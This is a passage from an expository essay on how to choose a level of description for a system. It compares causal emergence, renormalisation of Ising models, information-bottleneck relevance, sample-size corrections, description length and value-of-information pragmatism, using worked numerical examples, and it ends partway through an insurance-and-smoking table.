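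He then moves step by step from the finest level to a coarser one and records how much the score rises at each step. A level counts as contributing if it adds something that the earlier levels on the path didn't have. In one eight-state example, four of the states behave identically. Merging them raises the score from about two-thirds to 1, and further merging adds nothing. The entropy of the gains measures how widely they are spread over the path. Hoel compared two similar eight-state systems and found that this entropy was 2.07 bits for the one with structure at an intermediate scale and 1.67 bits for the one without.

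To stop the result from depending on the path, Jansma and Hoel consider every partition at once. A level's contribution is its score minus the highest score of any finer level, and only levels with a positive contribution count. In one six-state system, the finest level scores 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs scores 0.84, while a poor grouping into three blocks scores 0.13 because its blocks have unpredictable successors. The unnormalised scores would be about 1.6 bits for the finest level and 1.3 for the pairs, so the finest level would have ranked highest under the original theory.

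Jansma and Hoel's clearest example has one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states. Only five of its 52 partitions contribute, and the one that contributes most groups the states into source, cycle and sinks, as most people would. By building systems out of cycles, they also produced cases where only one of 877 partitions contributes.

These are small systems with known transition probabilities, chosen to have an obvious structure. Jansma and Hoel checked every partition for systems with up to about eight states, and used an approximate search for networks with 40. They call the work a proof of principle, so we don't yet know how short the lists are for systems that nobody designed.

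### Causal scores in the three-bit process

For the three-bit process, four of the 16 closed levels contribute if we compare each with the finer closed levels:

| Level | Effective information, in bits | Normalised score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all three" | 1.538 | 0.513 | 0.51 |
| "b1 and b2" | 1.419 | 0.710 | 0.20 |
| "b1 and b3" | 1.038 | 0.519 | 0.01 |
| "b1" | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.21 |

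The other 12 add nothing, which supports Hoel's reply to people who rely on closure. He argues that a closed level is a valid summary of the system, but that its validity doesn't show that it adds anything to an account of what causes what. For example, the parity of all three bits is a valid summary, but it scores 0.07.

The list grows again if we drop the requirement of closure, as Jansma and Hoel do. They report that checking for closure made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. The check does make some difference in the three-bit process. Without it, the partition that records b2 only if b1 is 0 joins the list, because it scores 0.739, which is higher than the score of "b1 and b2". This cuts the contribution of "b1" to 0.18 or less.

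The two versions of the score rank the main candidates in opposite orders. Effective information is highest for all three bits together and lowest for b1. Under the original theory, there is no emergence here because no coarser level can score higher than the exact state. The normalised score is highest for b1. Both scores are calculated correctly from the same probabilities, and they differ only in whether we divide by log₂ n.

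This affects Hoel's answer to the critics of the uniform distribution. He points out that the new theory doesn't need it, because the score can rise at coarser levels even if we use the frequencies with which the states actually occur. This happens in the three-bit process, where the states are all equally common, as are the blocks of every closed level, so the uniform distribution doesn't have to be imposed. But mutual information can't increase when we merge states and keep their actual frequencies. It falls from 1.538 bits to 0.919 as we go from three bits to one, and the score rises only because the divisor falls by a larger proportion, from 3 to 1.

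Whenever we use actual frequencies with the score based on determinism and degeneracy, the whole gain in score must come from the divisor. The revised theory therefore depends on how we penalise size rather than on the intervention. Dividing by log₂ n is a natural choice, since it gives the information as a fraction of the most that n states could carry. But Hoel allows that someone who wants a single, detailed level could put the size term back and weigh it against the gain in score, which would introduce another exchange rate much like β.

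### Causal power or better description

Dewhurst raises a different objection, about what the score measures. If a coarse level had additional causal power, something new should happen when we intervene on it. But we can't set a gas to 20 degrees without also setting its molecules moving in some particular way, so every intervention on the coarse level is also an intervention on the fine one. In his view, moving to the coarse level changes only our description, which lets us predict the results of our interventions more reliably. He calls this epistemic emergence, meaning that it concerns what we can know and explain.

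Hoel answers that predicting something is different from identifying its cause. The positions of all the molecules in a room would predict the reading on a thermostat. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of molecules wasn't, because many others would have produced the same reading. The revised theory also claims less than the original, since coarse levels now add to the finest level's causal contribution instead of replacing it.

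The disagreement matters less for choosing a level than for the philosophy of mind, where people want to know whether thoughts cause anything that neurons don't. Dewhurst suggests reading Hoel's levels as "real patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for regularities that allow a more efficient description than listing every detail. In the version Dewhurst adopts, a description's efficiency doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Someone who thinks the levels are only descriptions can therefore still accept that the dynamics favour a few of them, once people agree on how to measure efficiency.

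## The view that physics keeps what matters at long distances

Renormalisation is a standard method in physics for moving from a detailed description of a system to a coarser one. Physicists average over the smallest details, rewrite the model in terms of what is left so that it has the same form as before, and repeat. As the description gets coarser, the effects of some quantities fade and those of others grow. The ones that grow determine how the system behaves at large scales. Renormalisation therefore identifies the variables that a description at any large scale has to include, whereas informational closure and causal emergence each give a list of levels.

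### Removing every second spin

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet. In one dimension it is a long row of spins, each either +1 or −1, in which neighbours tend to agree. The probability of a row is proportional to

exp(K x₁x₂ + K x₂x₃ + K x₃x₄ + …),

where the coupling K measures how strong the tendency is. Heating the magnet lowers K. At K = 0 the spins are independent fair coins, and at K = 1 neighbours agree 88% of the time.

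To remove the spin x₂, we add up the probabilities for x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1. The terms that contain x₂ add up to e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if x₁ and x₃ agree and to 2 if they disagree. Once x₂ is gone, x₁ and x₃ therefore behave like direct neighbours with a new coupling K′, where

e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2.

This is equivalent to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The second form is easier to interpret. The correlation between neighbours is tanh K, and the correlation between spins two places apart is its square. If we remove every second spin, spins that were two places apart become neighbours.

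The new row has half as many spins but is still an Ising chain, so we can repeat the step. A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11.

### Flow, fixed points and relevance

Physicists call the path that a model takes under repeated steps its flow, and they call a model that the step leaves unchanged a fixed point. The chain has one fixed point at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K, where they all agree. Any chain with a finite coupling flows towards independent spins, but it does so slowly when K is large, because each step then lowers K by only about 0.35. A coupling of 10, for example, becomes 9.65.

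Near a fixed point, a quantity is relevant if it grows from step to step, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same. *Renormalization of Interacting Random Graph Models* (2025) credits this classification to Leo Kadanoff and Franz Wegner. For example, suppose a weak magnetic field h makes each spin slightly more likely to be +1. When we remove a spin, the effect of the field on it passes to its neighbours, and each step multiplies h by about 1 + tanh 2K:

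| Steps | Coupling K | Field h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.072 |

The field nearly doubles while the coupling is strong and levels off once the spins are almost independent. The field is relevant near the fixed point at infinite K and marginal near the one at K = 0.

A two-dimensional lattice also has a fixed point associated with a critical temperature, below which most spins line up and above which they don't. Two quantities are relevant there, the field and the distance from the critical temperature. Each time we halve the number of spins along each side, that distance roughly doubles, so a magnet that is 1% above the critical temperature becomes 2% above it, then 4%. Other details, such as whether the lattice is square or triangular, change the value of the critical temperature, but their other effects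 shrink with each halving.

*Multilevel Generative Samplers for Investigating Critical Phenomena* (2025) explains that systems with the same relevant quantities behave alike at large scales near their critical points, whatever they are made of. Physicists call this universality. For example, a fluid near the point where its liquid and vapour become indistinguishable follows the same laws as some magnets.

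Renormalisation provides a strong argument against the idea that all coarse descriptions are equally good. It picks out the variables that survive coarse-graining, which are the same for many different microscopic models, though it doesn't pick one scale. According to *A Law of Emergence* (2025), renormalisation identifies the relevant degrees of freedom (the variables that matter), while the paper's own method uses effective information to select the one scale between the parts and the whole that has the most causal power.

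### How to choose the coarse variables

Removing every second spin, known as decimation, is only one way to coarse-grain a magnet. Another is the majority rule, which replaces each block of spins with a single spin pointing the way most of them do. Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, point out that several methods are plausible and some work noticeably better than others, but no clear criterion exists for choosing the best. In two dimensions, for instance, decimation immediately produces couplings between distant spins and among many spins at once, so the model no longer has its original form.

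Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a general criterion. They take a small block of the system, set aside a buffer of spins around it, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment. They then choose the coarse variable H for the block that maximises

I(H; environment).

The buffer filters out short-range correlations, so what H retains is information about distant parts of the system.

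Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained neural networks to find H from samples of a system, without giving them its equations. For blocks of 2 by 2 spins in the two-dimensional Ising model, the networks produced a version of the known majority rule. The researchers then applied up to four steps of the procedure to lattices of 128 by 128 spins. Systems that started below the critical temperature became colder and those that started above it became hotter. This difference let them locate the critical temperature to within 1%. Their estimate of the exponent that describes how quickly the range of correlations grows near that temperature was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

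A harder test was the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a lattice so that each site belongs to exactly one domino. The variables that matter at long distances are patterns in the arrangement of dominoes that behave like electric fields. The networks learned these variables from samples alone, whereas physicists had found them through a mathematical mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were strongly tied to each other but unrelated to anything else. The networks learned to leave these pairs out, because they contain no information about distant sites.

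Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, gave a theoretical reason for this success. They proved that if H retains all the block's information about the environment, the coarse model has no longer-range interactions than the original. Usually no H meets that condition, because physicists fix the block size and the kind of coarse variable in advance, so they also studied imperfect retention. In the Ising chain, with blocks of two spins, rules that retained more information generally produced weaker long-range and many-spin couplings. Decimation did best and the majority rule did worst. They found similar results for a chain with random couplings.

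The majority rule does badly in the chain because H's resolution is too low. The sum of two spins can be −2, 0 or 2, and it carries more information about the environment than either spin alone. But an H with only two values can't distinguish all three sums, so keeping one spin and ignoring the other works better. The best variable therefore depends on how many values we allow H to have, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion doesn't determine that number.

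*Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* (2020) provides some independent support for the criterion. It used a different method to learn an optimal renormalisation step for the Ising model, and found that the step also maximised information about the environment.

Bertoni and Renes dispute the claim that retaining long-range information is the best way to keep the coarse model simple. They show that coarse-graining one block can create new couplings only among the spins on its boundary. To keep these couplings weak, we should maximise the information that H retains about the block's immediate neighbours. This is nearly the opposite of using a buffer, but the two criteria are related because all the block's information about distant spins passes through its neighbours.

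They tested their version on the two-dimensional Ising model by checking all 65,536 ways to map a block of four spins to one. The best map changed with temperature. Above about 2.8 times the critical temperature it was decimation, and closer to the critical temperature it was the majority rule, with different ways to break ties. A little below the critical temperature, the best map set the coarse spin to the magnet's overall direction unless all four spins pointed the other way. The criterion thus gives definite answers, but only after we decide whether we care more about distant spins or about a simple model.

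### Relevance in the information bottleneck

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion is closely related to the information bottleneck, with the block as X and its environment as Y, but they fix the number of values H can take instead of a trade-off parameter β. A feature is then relevant in the bottleneck's sense if it reveals a lot about the environment, whereas physicists call a feature relevant if it grows under renormalisation.

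Gordon and colleagues proved that these two kinds of relevance match under certain conditions. Their system is a cylinder with short-range interactions, and the block and its environment are sections of the cylinder separated by a buffer. If the buffer is long compared with the circumference and we compress strongly, the best latent depends on the block only through its most relevant quantity, the one whose correlations decay most slowly with distance. They tested this numerically on the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, on a cylinder only three spins around. The bottleneck kept nothing until β reached the predicted threshold, then began to keep the magnetisation.

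The threshold for β depends on the length of the buffer. For the critical Ising model on a wide cylinder, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.8 if the buffer is as long as the circumference, and about 23 if it is twice as long. Someone using β = 10 would therefore keep some information about the magnetisation with the shorter buffer and none with the longer one. The theorem establishes which feature enters first, but whether it enters at all depends on β and the buffer length.

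Kline and Palmer studied the Gaussian case, where we saw that two rounds of compression amount to one stronger round. They define a rescaling factor

b = β / (β − 1),

which multiplies from one round to the next, as changes of length do in renormalisation. Two rounds at β = 3 each have a factor of 1.5, which makes 2.25 in total, the factor for a single round at β = 1.8. No compression corresponds to b = 1.

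The factor b has no built-in connection to physical length. Physicists usually discard short wavelengths first, whereas the bottleneck discards whatever reveals least about Y. Kline and Palmer show that choosing Y is equivalent to choosing which features count as small-scale. They see this as an advantage in biology, where one might want "large scale" to mean important for some function of an organism, but it leaves the modeller to decide what counts as a long distance. Their results also cover only Gaussian variables with finitely many dimensions, which excludes the critical points where renormalisation has been most successful.

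Even physical systems don't always have one obvious notion of distance. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to apply renormalisation to neural networks, where scale could mean depth in the network, noise level or length of text. They don't expect to find a single canonical scheme, but they point out that in physics many schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, so an arbitrary choice often does little harm.

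### Why the steps don't form a symmetry group

The steps of the renormalisation group form a semigroup, meaning that any two of them combine into a single larger step. Removing every other spin from a chain twice, for example, is the same as keeping every fourth spin. Despite the name, the steps generally don't form a group, because no inverse can recover the spins we removed.

Sometimes we can't recover the original model. If K is −1, neighbouring spins tend to be opposite, so spins two places apart tend to be the same. Removing every second spin then gives a coupling of 0.66, the same as when K is 1.

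Mori and Nagasawa (2026), in *Informational and algebraic renormalization group*, measure how much information about the original state is lost when quantum systems, including finite ones, are coarse-grained. They prove that this amount never falls with further coarse-graining. They also measure a state's distance from the fixed point that its flow leads to on average, and show that this distance never increases along the flow.

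*Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) explains that an operation on the coarse region alone can undo a coarse-graining step if the step keeps all of the region's mutual information with its surroundings. This exception to irreversibility restores the original probabilities but not the particular details that were lost, so the fine and coarse levels still differ. For example, if a region contains a bit that is unrelated to everything else, we can delete the bit and later replace it with a fresh coin toss. The statistics stay the same, but the new bit matches the old one only half the time. Bertoni and Renes note that useful steps rarely keep all the mutual information.

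Since the steps lose information, we have to decide how many to take. The flow doesn't provide a useful stopping point in the Ising chain, because it ends at independent spins, where the coupling we wanted to describe has vanished. The chain arguably has a natural length, since at K = 1 correlations fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 3.7 spins, and it would be reasonable to use blocks of about that size. But we would be adding this rule to renormalisation, and we would still have to decide how much to record about each block.

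### The three-bit process at longer horizons

The repeating three-bit process is three independent Ising chains laid out in time. For each bit, the correlation between successive readings is again tanh K, so the coupling K is 2.30 for b1, 1.05 for b2 and 0.42 for b3. Skipping every second reading squares the correlations, as removing every second spin does.

The time between readings plays the role of the buffer. The table shows each bit's correlation with its later value, along with the exchange rates at which the best bottleneck latent contains information about b1 but none about the other two bits:

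| Steps ahead | b1 | b2 | b3 | Only b1 enters for β between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.04 and 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.2 and 12 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.00000001 | 2.2 and 20,700 |
| 100 | 0.13 | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 57 and 4 × 10²¹ |

The long-distance view is most convincing here. One step ahead, a small change in β can be enough to include b2. Twenty steps ahead, b1 still gives 0.35 bits about its later value, whereas b2 gives 0.00003, so people with very different priorities would agree to keep b1 and drop the rest. The order in which the bits fade also doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

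*Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) finds the same result in more realistic systems. It shows that the variables that the bottleneck selects as most predictive are the ones that decay most slowly. In fluid flows these are typically large, coherent patterns, while variations over shorter distances decay faster.

But as with natural latents, the answer depends on the interval between readings. Someone who needs to predict the next reading has good reason to keep b2, while someone looking 1,000 steps ahead has almost no use even for b1, since its correlation has fallen to about two billionths. A long horizon makes the choice of β matter much less, but only because the choice of horizon has already mostly determined what to keep.

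### Systems that look the same at every scale

In the Ising chain and the three-bit process, correlations fade at a definite rate, so each system at least has a characteristic length or time. A system at a critical point has none. In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, the correlation between distant spins is proportional to

1 / r^(1/4),

where r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance multiplies the correlation by 0.84, whether we go from 10 spins to 20 or from a million to two million. Away from the critical temperature, correlations at long distances fall exponentially, and the range over which they fall gives us a length to use as a guide.

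If we coarse-grain the critical model repeatedly, it approaches a fixed point, where each coarser description has the same statistical form as the finer one it came from. Changing the scale is then a symmetry of the statistics, so no level is statistically special. Someone who saw a picture of the spins without a scale bar couldn't tell how many coarse-graining steps had produced it.

The exact symmetry here requires an infinite system, as did the earlier exception, where shifting time in an endless sequence of coin tosses turned a finer latent into a coarser one. But shifting time loses no information, while each coarse-graining step discards spins that we can't recover. The finer level therefore still determines the coarser one and not the reverse, even though their statistics are identical.

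Real magnets are finite, and the distance between atoms sets a smallest scale. A magnet one centimetre across, with atoms 0.3 nanometres apart, allows about 25 halvings before one block covers the whole magnet. The entropy proof still applies, since each halving leaves fewer spins. But at the critical temperature, most of these levels would have almost the same correlations between neighbouring blocks, so we couldn't use those correlations to choose a level.

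## The view that the data decide how much detail is warranted

Even when a system looks the same at every scale, we have only a limited sample of it, which can't support unlimited detail. The proposals so far mostly assume that we know the joint probabilities of X and Y. In practice we have to estimate them, and if we divide the data too finely, we start to describe accidents of the sample. On one view, the right level is therefore the finest one that the evidence supports. On a related view, it is at a corner in the trade-off curve, where further detail suddenly becomes much less useful.

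### Correcting for the size of the sample

If two people each toss a fair coin 20 times and compare their records, the records will usually look slightly related. Their estimate of the mutual information will average about 0.04 bits, although the true value is zero. Estimates of information from small samples tend to be too high, and dividing the data more finely makes the error worse.

Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, subtract this bias from the bottleneck's estimate of how much a latent reveals about Y. For a hard partition, the corrected figure is

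I_corrected = I_estimated − K m / (2 N ln 2),

where m is the number of clusters (the blocks of the partition), K is the number of values Y can take and N is the number of observations. Each extra cluster usually adds less information than the last, while the correction grows by the same amount each time. The corrected figure should therefore reach a maximum, or at least level off.

Still and Bialek tested this on 50 simulated objects, each of which produced readings from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The objects came in five types, which differed only in how widely their readings spread, and the researchers sorted the readings into 100 bins. With 100 readings per object, N is 5,000 and the correction subtracts 0.014 bits per cluster. The corrected information peaked at four clusters, so the fifth appeared to add less than 0.014 bits. With 200 readings per object, the correction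 per cluster halved and the peak moved to five clusters, where it stayed in every larger sample they tried, up to 5,000 readings per object. In other tests, where the types overlapped heavily and data were scarce, the method found too few clusters.

The corrected curve probably has a maximum because the correction subtracts slightly too much. The formula counts all 100 bins, including outer ones that the narrower distributions hardly ever reach. For a fixed partition, an exact correction would on average recover the true information, which never falls when we split a cluster. The curve would then level off without falling.

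We get a clearer maximum if we ask how well the estimated probabilities predict new readings. Errors in the estimates cost about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits per block, which is 5.05/N in the three-bit example. Adding b2 to "b1" creates two more blocks and gains 0.5 bits, so it improves predictions once we have about 20 pairs of readings. Adding b3 creates four more blocks and gains only 0.119 bits, so it takes about 170 pairs. (The formula is only rough for such small samples.)

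Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, applied the correction to causal states, which group pasts that give the same predictions. They used sequences of only 100 symbols and predicted the next two symbols from the last three. With these settings, the correction subtracts 0.023 bits for each state. For a process that never produces two 0s in a row, the corrected information peaked at two states, the true number.

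For the machine that prints its 1s in pairs, the corrected measure peaked at three states, although the machine has only two. The extra state covers the past 111, which doesn't show whether the machine is halfway through a pair. A longer past would usually show this. The correction therefore found the right number of states for a three-symbol memory, but the researchers had chosen that length.

### Description length

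Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in the 1970s, treats choosing a model as a compression problem. We imagine sending the data in two parts, first the model and then whatever the model leaves unexplained. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

To choose a partition this way, suppose the receiver already has N readings of X and we want to send the matching readings of Y. We send the partition, then the probabilities of Y for each block, then Y itself in a code that uses those probabilities. With m blocks, there are m(K − 1) probabilities to send. N observations determine each of them only to within about 1/√N, so we need about ½ log₂ N bits for each. The total is roughly

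N H(Y|T) + ½ m (K − 1) log₂ N + bits to name the partition.

A finer partition shortens the first term and lengthens the second. In the three-bit example, naming any of the 4,140 partitions takes about 12 bits, so this term doesn't affect the choice. Adding b2 shortens the message once there are about 90 pairs of readings, and adding b3 does so after about 1,200. These thresholds are several times higher than those for prediction. Two reasonable ways to penalise detail therefore give different answers on whether to include b3 for any sample between 170 and 1,200 pairs.

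The thresholds also depend on what we assume about the system. If we know that the bits flip independently and that 0 and 1 are equally likely to flip, we need only one probability for each bit. Including b3 then shortens the message after fewer than 20 pairs. So the sample size alone doesn't determine the level, even when description length is the criterion.

*Minimax entropy* (2025) similarly points out that seeking the shortest description doesn't tell us which features of the data to measure, and that a single system has a range of useful models. Once we have chosen the features, the model with the shortest description is the one with the most entropy that still matches the measurements. Still and colleagues also object that the model part of the message grows with the logarithm of the sample size, even for a fair coin, which has no structure to describe.

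### Resolution and relevance

Matteo Marsili and colleagues proposed a stopping point that uses only how often each label occurs in a sample. *Minimum Description Length codes are critical* (2018) defines the resolution of a sample as the entropy of its labels. The relevance is the entropy of the number of times a reading's label occurs. Suppose eight readings carry the label a four times, b twice, and c and d once each. The resolution is 1.75 bits. The relevance is lower, at 1.5 bits, because we can't tell c and d apart by frequency.

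If a thousand temperature readings with ten decimal places are all different, every label occurs once, so the resolution is as high as it can be and the relevance is zero. Rounding the readings makes some values more common than others, which raises the relevance. If we keep rounding until every reading has the same label, both the resolution and the relevance fall to zero.

Marsili and colleagues study samples with the highest possible relevance at each resolution. Starting from the finest description, we at first gain more than one bit of relevance for each bit of resolution we give up. *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (2018) identifies the best trade-off as the point where giving up one bit of resolution gains exactly one bit of relevance, which is also where the sum of resolution and relevance is highest. Coarsening counts as lossless compression up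 to that point and as lossy compression beyond it.

At this point the labels follow Zipf's law: the second most common label occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) notes that words, antibodies and the firing patterns of neurons in the retina follow the law, as we would expect if they represent things efficiently. It adds that this doesn't explain why or how the pattern arises in any particular system. According to *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025), common words follow the law, but rarer words depart from it in most languages.

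The proposal needs no target Y, which is an advantage when nobody knows what matters, but without one the measures can't separate signal from noise in a well-sampled variable. With a million readings of the three-bit example, all eight states will almost certainly occur a different number of times. The relevance then equals the resolution, and their sum is highest for "all three", as it would be even if b3 had nothing to do with Y. The measures are more informative when the sample is small compared with the number of possible labels.

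### Simpler models from limited data

Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, argue for simplicity without appealing to overfitting. They choose the prior (the probabilities we give to parameter values before seeing any data) that lets us learn the most from a planned experiment. This is the prior that maximises the mutual information between the model's adjustable parameters and the experiment's results.

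Suppose we will toss a coin of unknown bias just once. The best prior gives probability one half to a coin that always lands heads and one half to a coin that never does. We then learn which coin we have from one toss, gaining a full bit of information. Spreading the prior over intermediate biases would make the result harder to interpret.

With more tosses, the best prior includes more possible biases, but always a finite number. That number grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses support about 2.5 times as many biases. When we recorded a coin's bias in bands and weighted the errors of a natural latent equally, quadrupling the tosses only doubled the best number of bands.

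The method can remove some of a model's parameters altogether. Mattingly and colleagues consider a radioactive source that contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates. If the measurements are very noisy, the best prior allows only the extreme cases, in which each isotope either decays at once or never decays. With less noise, it includes sources whose isotopes share an intermediate rate. It includes sources with two different intermediate rates only when the measurements are quite precise. The precision of the measurements thus determines whether it is worth distinguishing the isotopes, and the method settles this before anyone has seen the results.

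### A level that moves with the sample

The main objection to all these rules is that the chosen level changes as data accumulate, so it describes the observer's evidence. Two laboratories with different budgets for collecting data would report different levels for the same system. Mattingly and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited data would justify an arbitrarily complicated model, but reply that nobody ever has unlimited data. If b3 flipped with probability 0.4999, including it would start to improve predictions after about 700 million pairs of readings. With enough data, the rules lead back to the minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps every difference, however small.

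In one test, Still and Bialek scattered points around a ring and grouped horizontal positions by their associated vertical positions. For samples of up to a few thousand points, the chosen number of clusters grew roughly as the two-thirds power of the sample size, so eight times the data gave four times the clusters. The number then levelled off at about 25. They had divided the horizontal axis into 50 bins, and the left and right halves of the ring are mirror images, so the bins could not support more clusters than that.

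They claim to have found only the largest number of clusters that the data can resolve in such cases, not the true number. That is the right number to look for when someone has to choose a model now. A clinic with twenty patients shouldn't use sixty grades of depression. But that limit comes from the clinic's records, and we can't infer from it how many grades of depression there are.

### Corners in the trade-off curve

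The trade-off curve itself doesn't depend on the sample. More data only give a better estimate of it, so if the curve has a sharp corner, the corner stays where it is. In *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, Strouse and Schwab measure how sharp a corner is by its kink angle. If a partition is optimal for every β from β_min to β_max, the angle is

θ = 90° − arctan(β_min) − arctan(1/β_max).

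This is the angle by which the curve turns at that partition. A large angle means that people with quite different exchange rates would choose the same partition. With the thresholds found earlier, the three-bit example gives:

| Latent | Optimal for β between | Kink angle |
|---|---|---|
| "b1" | 1.09 and 2.0 | 16° |
| "b1 and b2" | 2.0 and 8.4 | 20° |
| "all three" | 8.4 and infinity | 7° |

The rule selects "b1 and b2", but only narrowly, and this result depends on measuring robustness by an angle. If we used the ratio of β_max to β_min instead, the rule would select "all three", because that option's ratio is infinite.

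Strouse and Schwab applied the rule to points on a plane. They let X be a point's identity and Y its location, blurred by a chosen smoothing width so that nearby points overlap. For three equally spaced clusters of equal size, the solution with three clusters had by far the largest kink angle over a wide range of smoothing widths.

### Mapping the whole frontier

The kink angle applies only to partitions that are optimal at some β. The Pareto frontier is broader and contains every partition that no other beats on both entropy and information about Y.

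Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, mapped the frontier for problems in which Y has two values. They used photographs of cats and dogs, noisy handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of pullovers and shirts, and an artificial example with known probabilities. For the photographs, they trained a neural network to estimate the probability that each showed a cat, then divided the range of probabilities into bins. They proved that the best partitions always use unbroken intervals, so a bin that contains both "almost certainly a cat" and "almost certainly a dog" must also contain the cases between.

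All four frontiers had corners, one for each number of bins, and the corners became fainter as the number increased. These corners don't show that the pictures fall into natural groups. A new bin with a small probability ε adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy, but the information it adds is only proportional to ε. When ε is tiny, the added entropy is much larger than the added information, so the frontier is flat just after each corner. This happens whenever we add a bin to smoothly varying data. The artificial example, which varies smoothly and has no groups, has the same corners.

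Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, extended the approach to targets with more than two values. They first grouped the 26 letters and the space by how well each group predicts the next character in Wikipedia articles. The frontier had clear corners where a partition separated the space from the letters, and vowels from most consonants. Smaller corners appeared where a partition separated q, which is rare but almost always comes before u.

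To check their search method, they reduced the alphabet to ten groups of characters and examined all 115,975 partitions of those groups. Only 94 lay on the frontier. In the full alphabet, typical random partitions lay far below it. The frontier therefore rules out most poor partitions, but 94 candidates is still many, and partitions just below the frontier would be nearly as good. In the worst case, where Y is a copy of X, the frontier rules out nothing, because every partition's information about Y equals its entropy, so none can have more information without also having more entropy.

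Tan and colleagues also tested the method on two mathematical groups with 16 elements each. The task was to predict the product of two elements after sorting both with the same partition. Some partitions are ideal for this, just as knowing whether two numbers are odd or even tells us whether their sum is odd or even. The ideal partitions come from subgroups, and they formed prominent corners at 1, 2 and 3 bits. The kink angles at these corners were all zero because the corners lie on one straight line, as optimal latents do when X determines Y. Tan and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a corner by how far it stands out from its neighbours on the frontier.

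Tan and colleagues also grouped colours by how well they identify objects in photographs, such as apples and bananas. They found few prominent corners and concluded that the spectrum has no clear number of colours. They don't regard this as a firm result. Colour gave only about 0.12 bits of information about the object, and their method ignores that some hues are closer together than others.

### When the corners are sharp

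A sharp corner appears when a system has separated scales, meaning that some distinctions are very informative, the rest are nearly useless and there is little in between. We can compare the three-bit example with a version in which b1 and b2 almost never change and b3 is almost pure noise:

| Flip probabilities | Kink angle of "b1 and b2" | Sample sizes for which "b1 and b2" predicts best |
|---|---|---|
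| 0.01, 0.11, 0.30 | 20° | about 20 to 170 pairs |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.499 | 45° | about 10 to 7 million pairs |

No angle on this curve can exceed 45°, because each extra bit stored can add at most one bit about Y. In the second system, people with almost any exchange rate and almost any amount of data would choose the same level. I think this answers the objection about sample size well. A large enough sample would still change the level, but the wide range over which it stays the same is a property of the system. For Still and Bialek's five types of object, the answer was the same from 10,000 observations to 250,000.

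The answer fails when usefulness declines gradually. Suppose X has ten independent bits that carry 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and so on down to 0.05 bits of information about Y. None of the partitions that keep the leading bits has a kink angle above 6°, and each increase in sample size justifies a little more detail. When Strouse and Schwab tried a single round cloud of points, no way of dividing it had a large kink angle at any smoothing width. That is the right result, but it gives no guidance to anyone who still has to divide the cloud.

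Other systems have more than one corner. Strouse and Schwab also tried three clusters, two of which were close together. The kink angle favoured three clusters at a smoothing width of 2, and two at a width of 8, where the close pair counted as one. At a width of 4 the two answers were about equally good. Both answers describe real gaps in the data, and collecting more points wouldn't show which smoothing width to use.

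## The view that the user's purpose sets the level

Someone who has to divide a round cloud of points usually has a reason for it, and pragmatists think this reason determines the level. On their view, a level is right for a person with a decision to make, and once we know the probabilities, options and payoffs, there is no further fact about which level is correct.

### Paying for detail

Kinney (2018), in *Getting the details just right*, illustrates the view with Jones, a smoker who developed lung cancer. We could explain the cancer by saying that Jones smoked, or by saying how many cigarettes he smoked. Which explanation is better depends on who wants it. A life-insurance agent who never sells to smokers has no use for the number, but one who sells to some light smokers would pay to know it. For Kinney, an explanation has the right amount of detail for a person if it includes all the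 information they would pay for and none they consider worthless.

Decision theory gives a formula for the price. The value of a latent T is the average payoff from choosing an action after learning T, minus the payoff from choosing without it:

VOI(T) = Σ p(t) maxₐ E[u | a, t] − maxₐ E[u | a],

where u is the payoff, a is an action and the sum runs over the values t. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, measure the cost of coarsening a latent by how much this value falls.

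Suppose a doctor and an insurer agree on invented figures for smoking and lung cancer. The insurer sells a £5,000 policy that pays £100,000 if the client develops the disease. The doctor can offer a £600 course that halves a smoker's risk and does nothing for a non-smoker, and values each cancer avoided at £100,000.

| Cigarettes a day | Share of people | Risk of cancer | Insurer's gain from selling | Doctor's gain from offering the course |
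|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% | £4,000 | −£600 |
| 1–10 | 20% | 4% | £1,000 | £1,400 |
| 11–20 | 10% | 8% | −£3,000 | £3,400 |
| Over 20 | 10% | 15% | −£10,000 | £6,900 |

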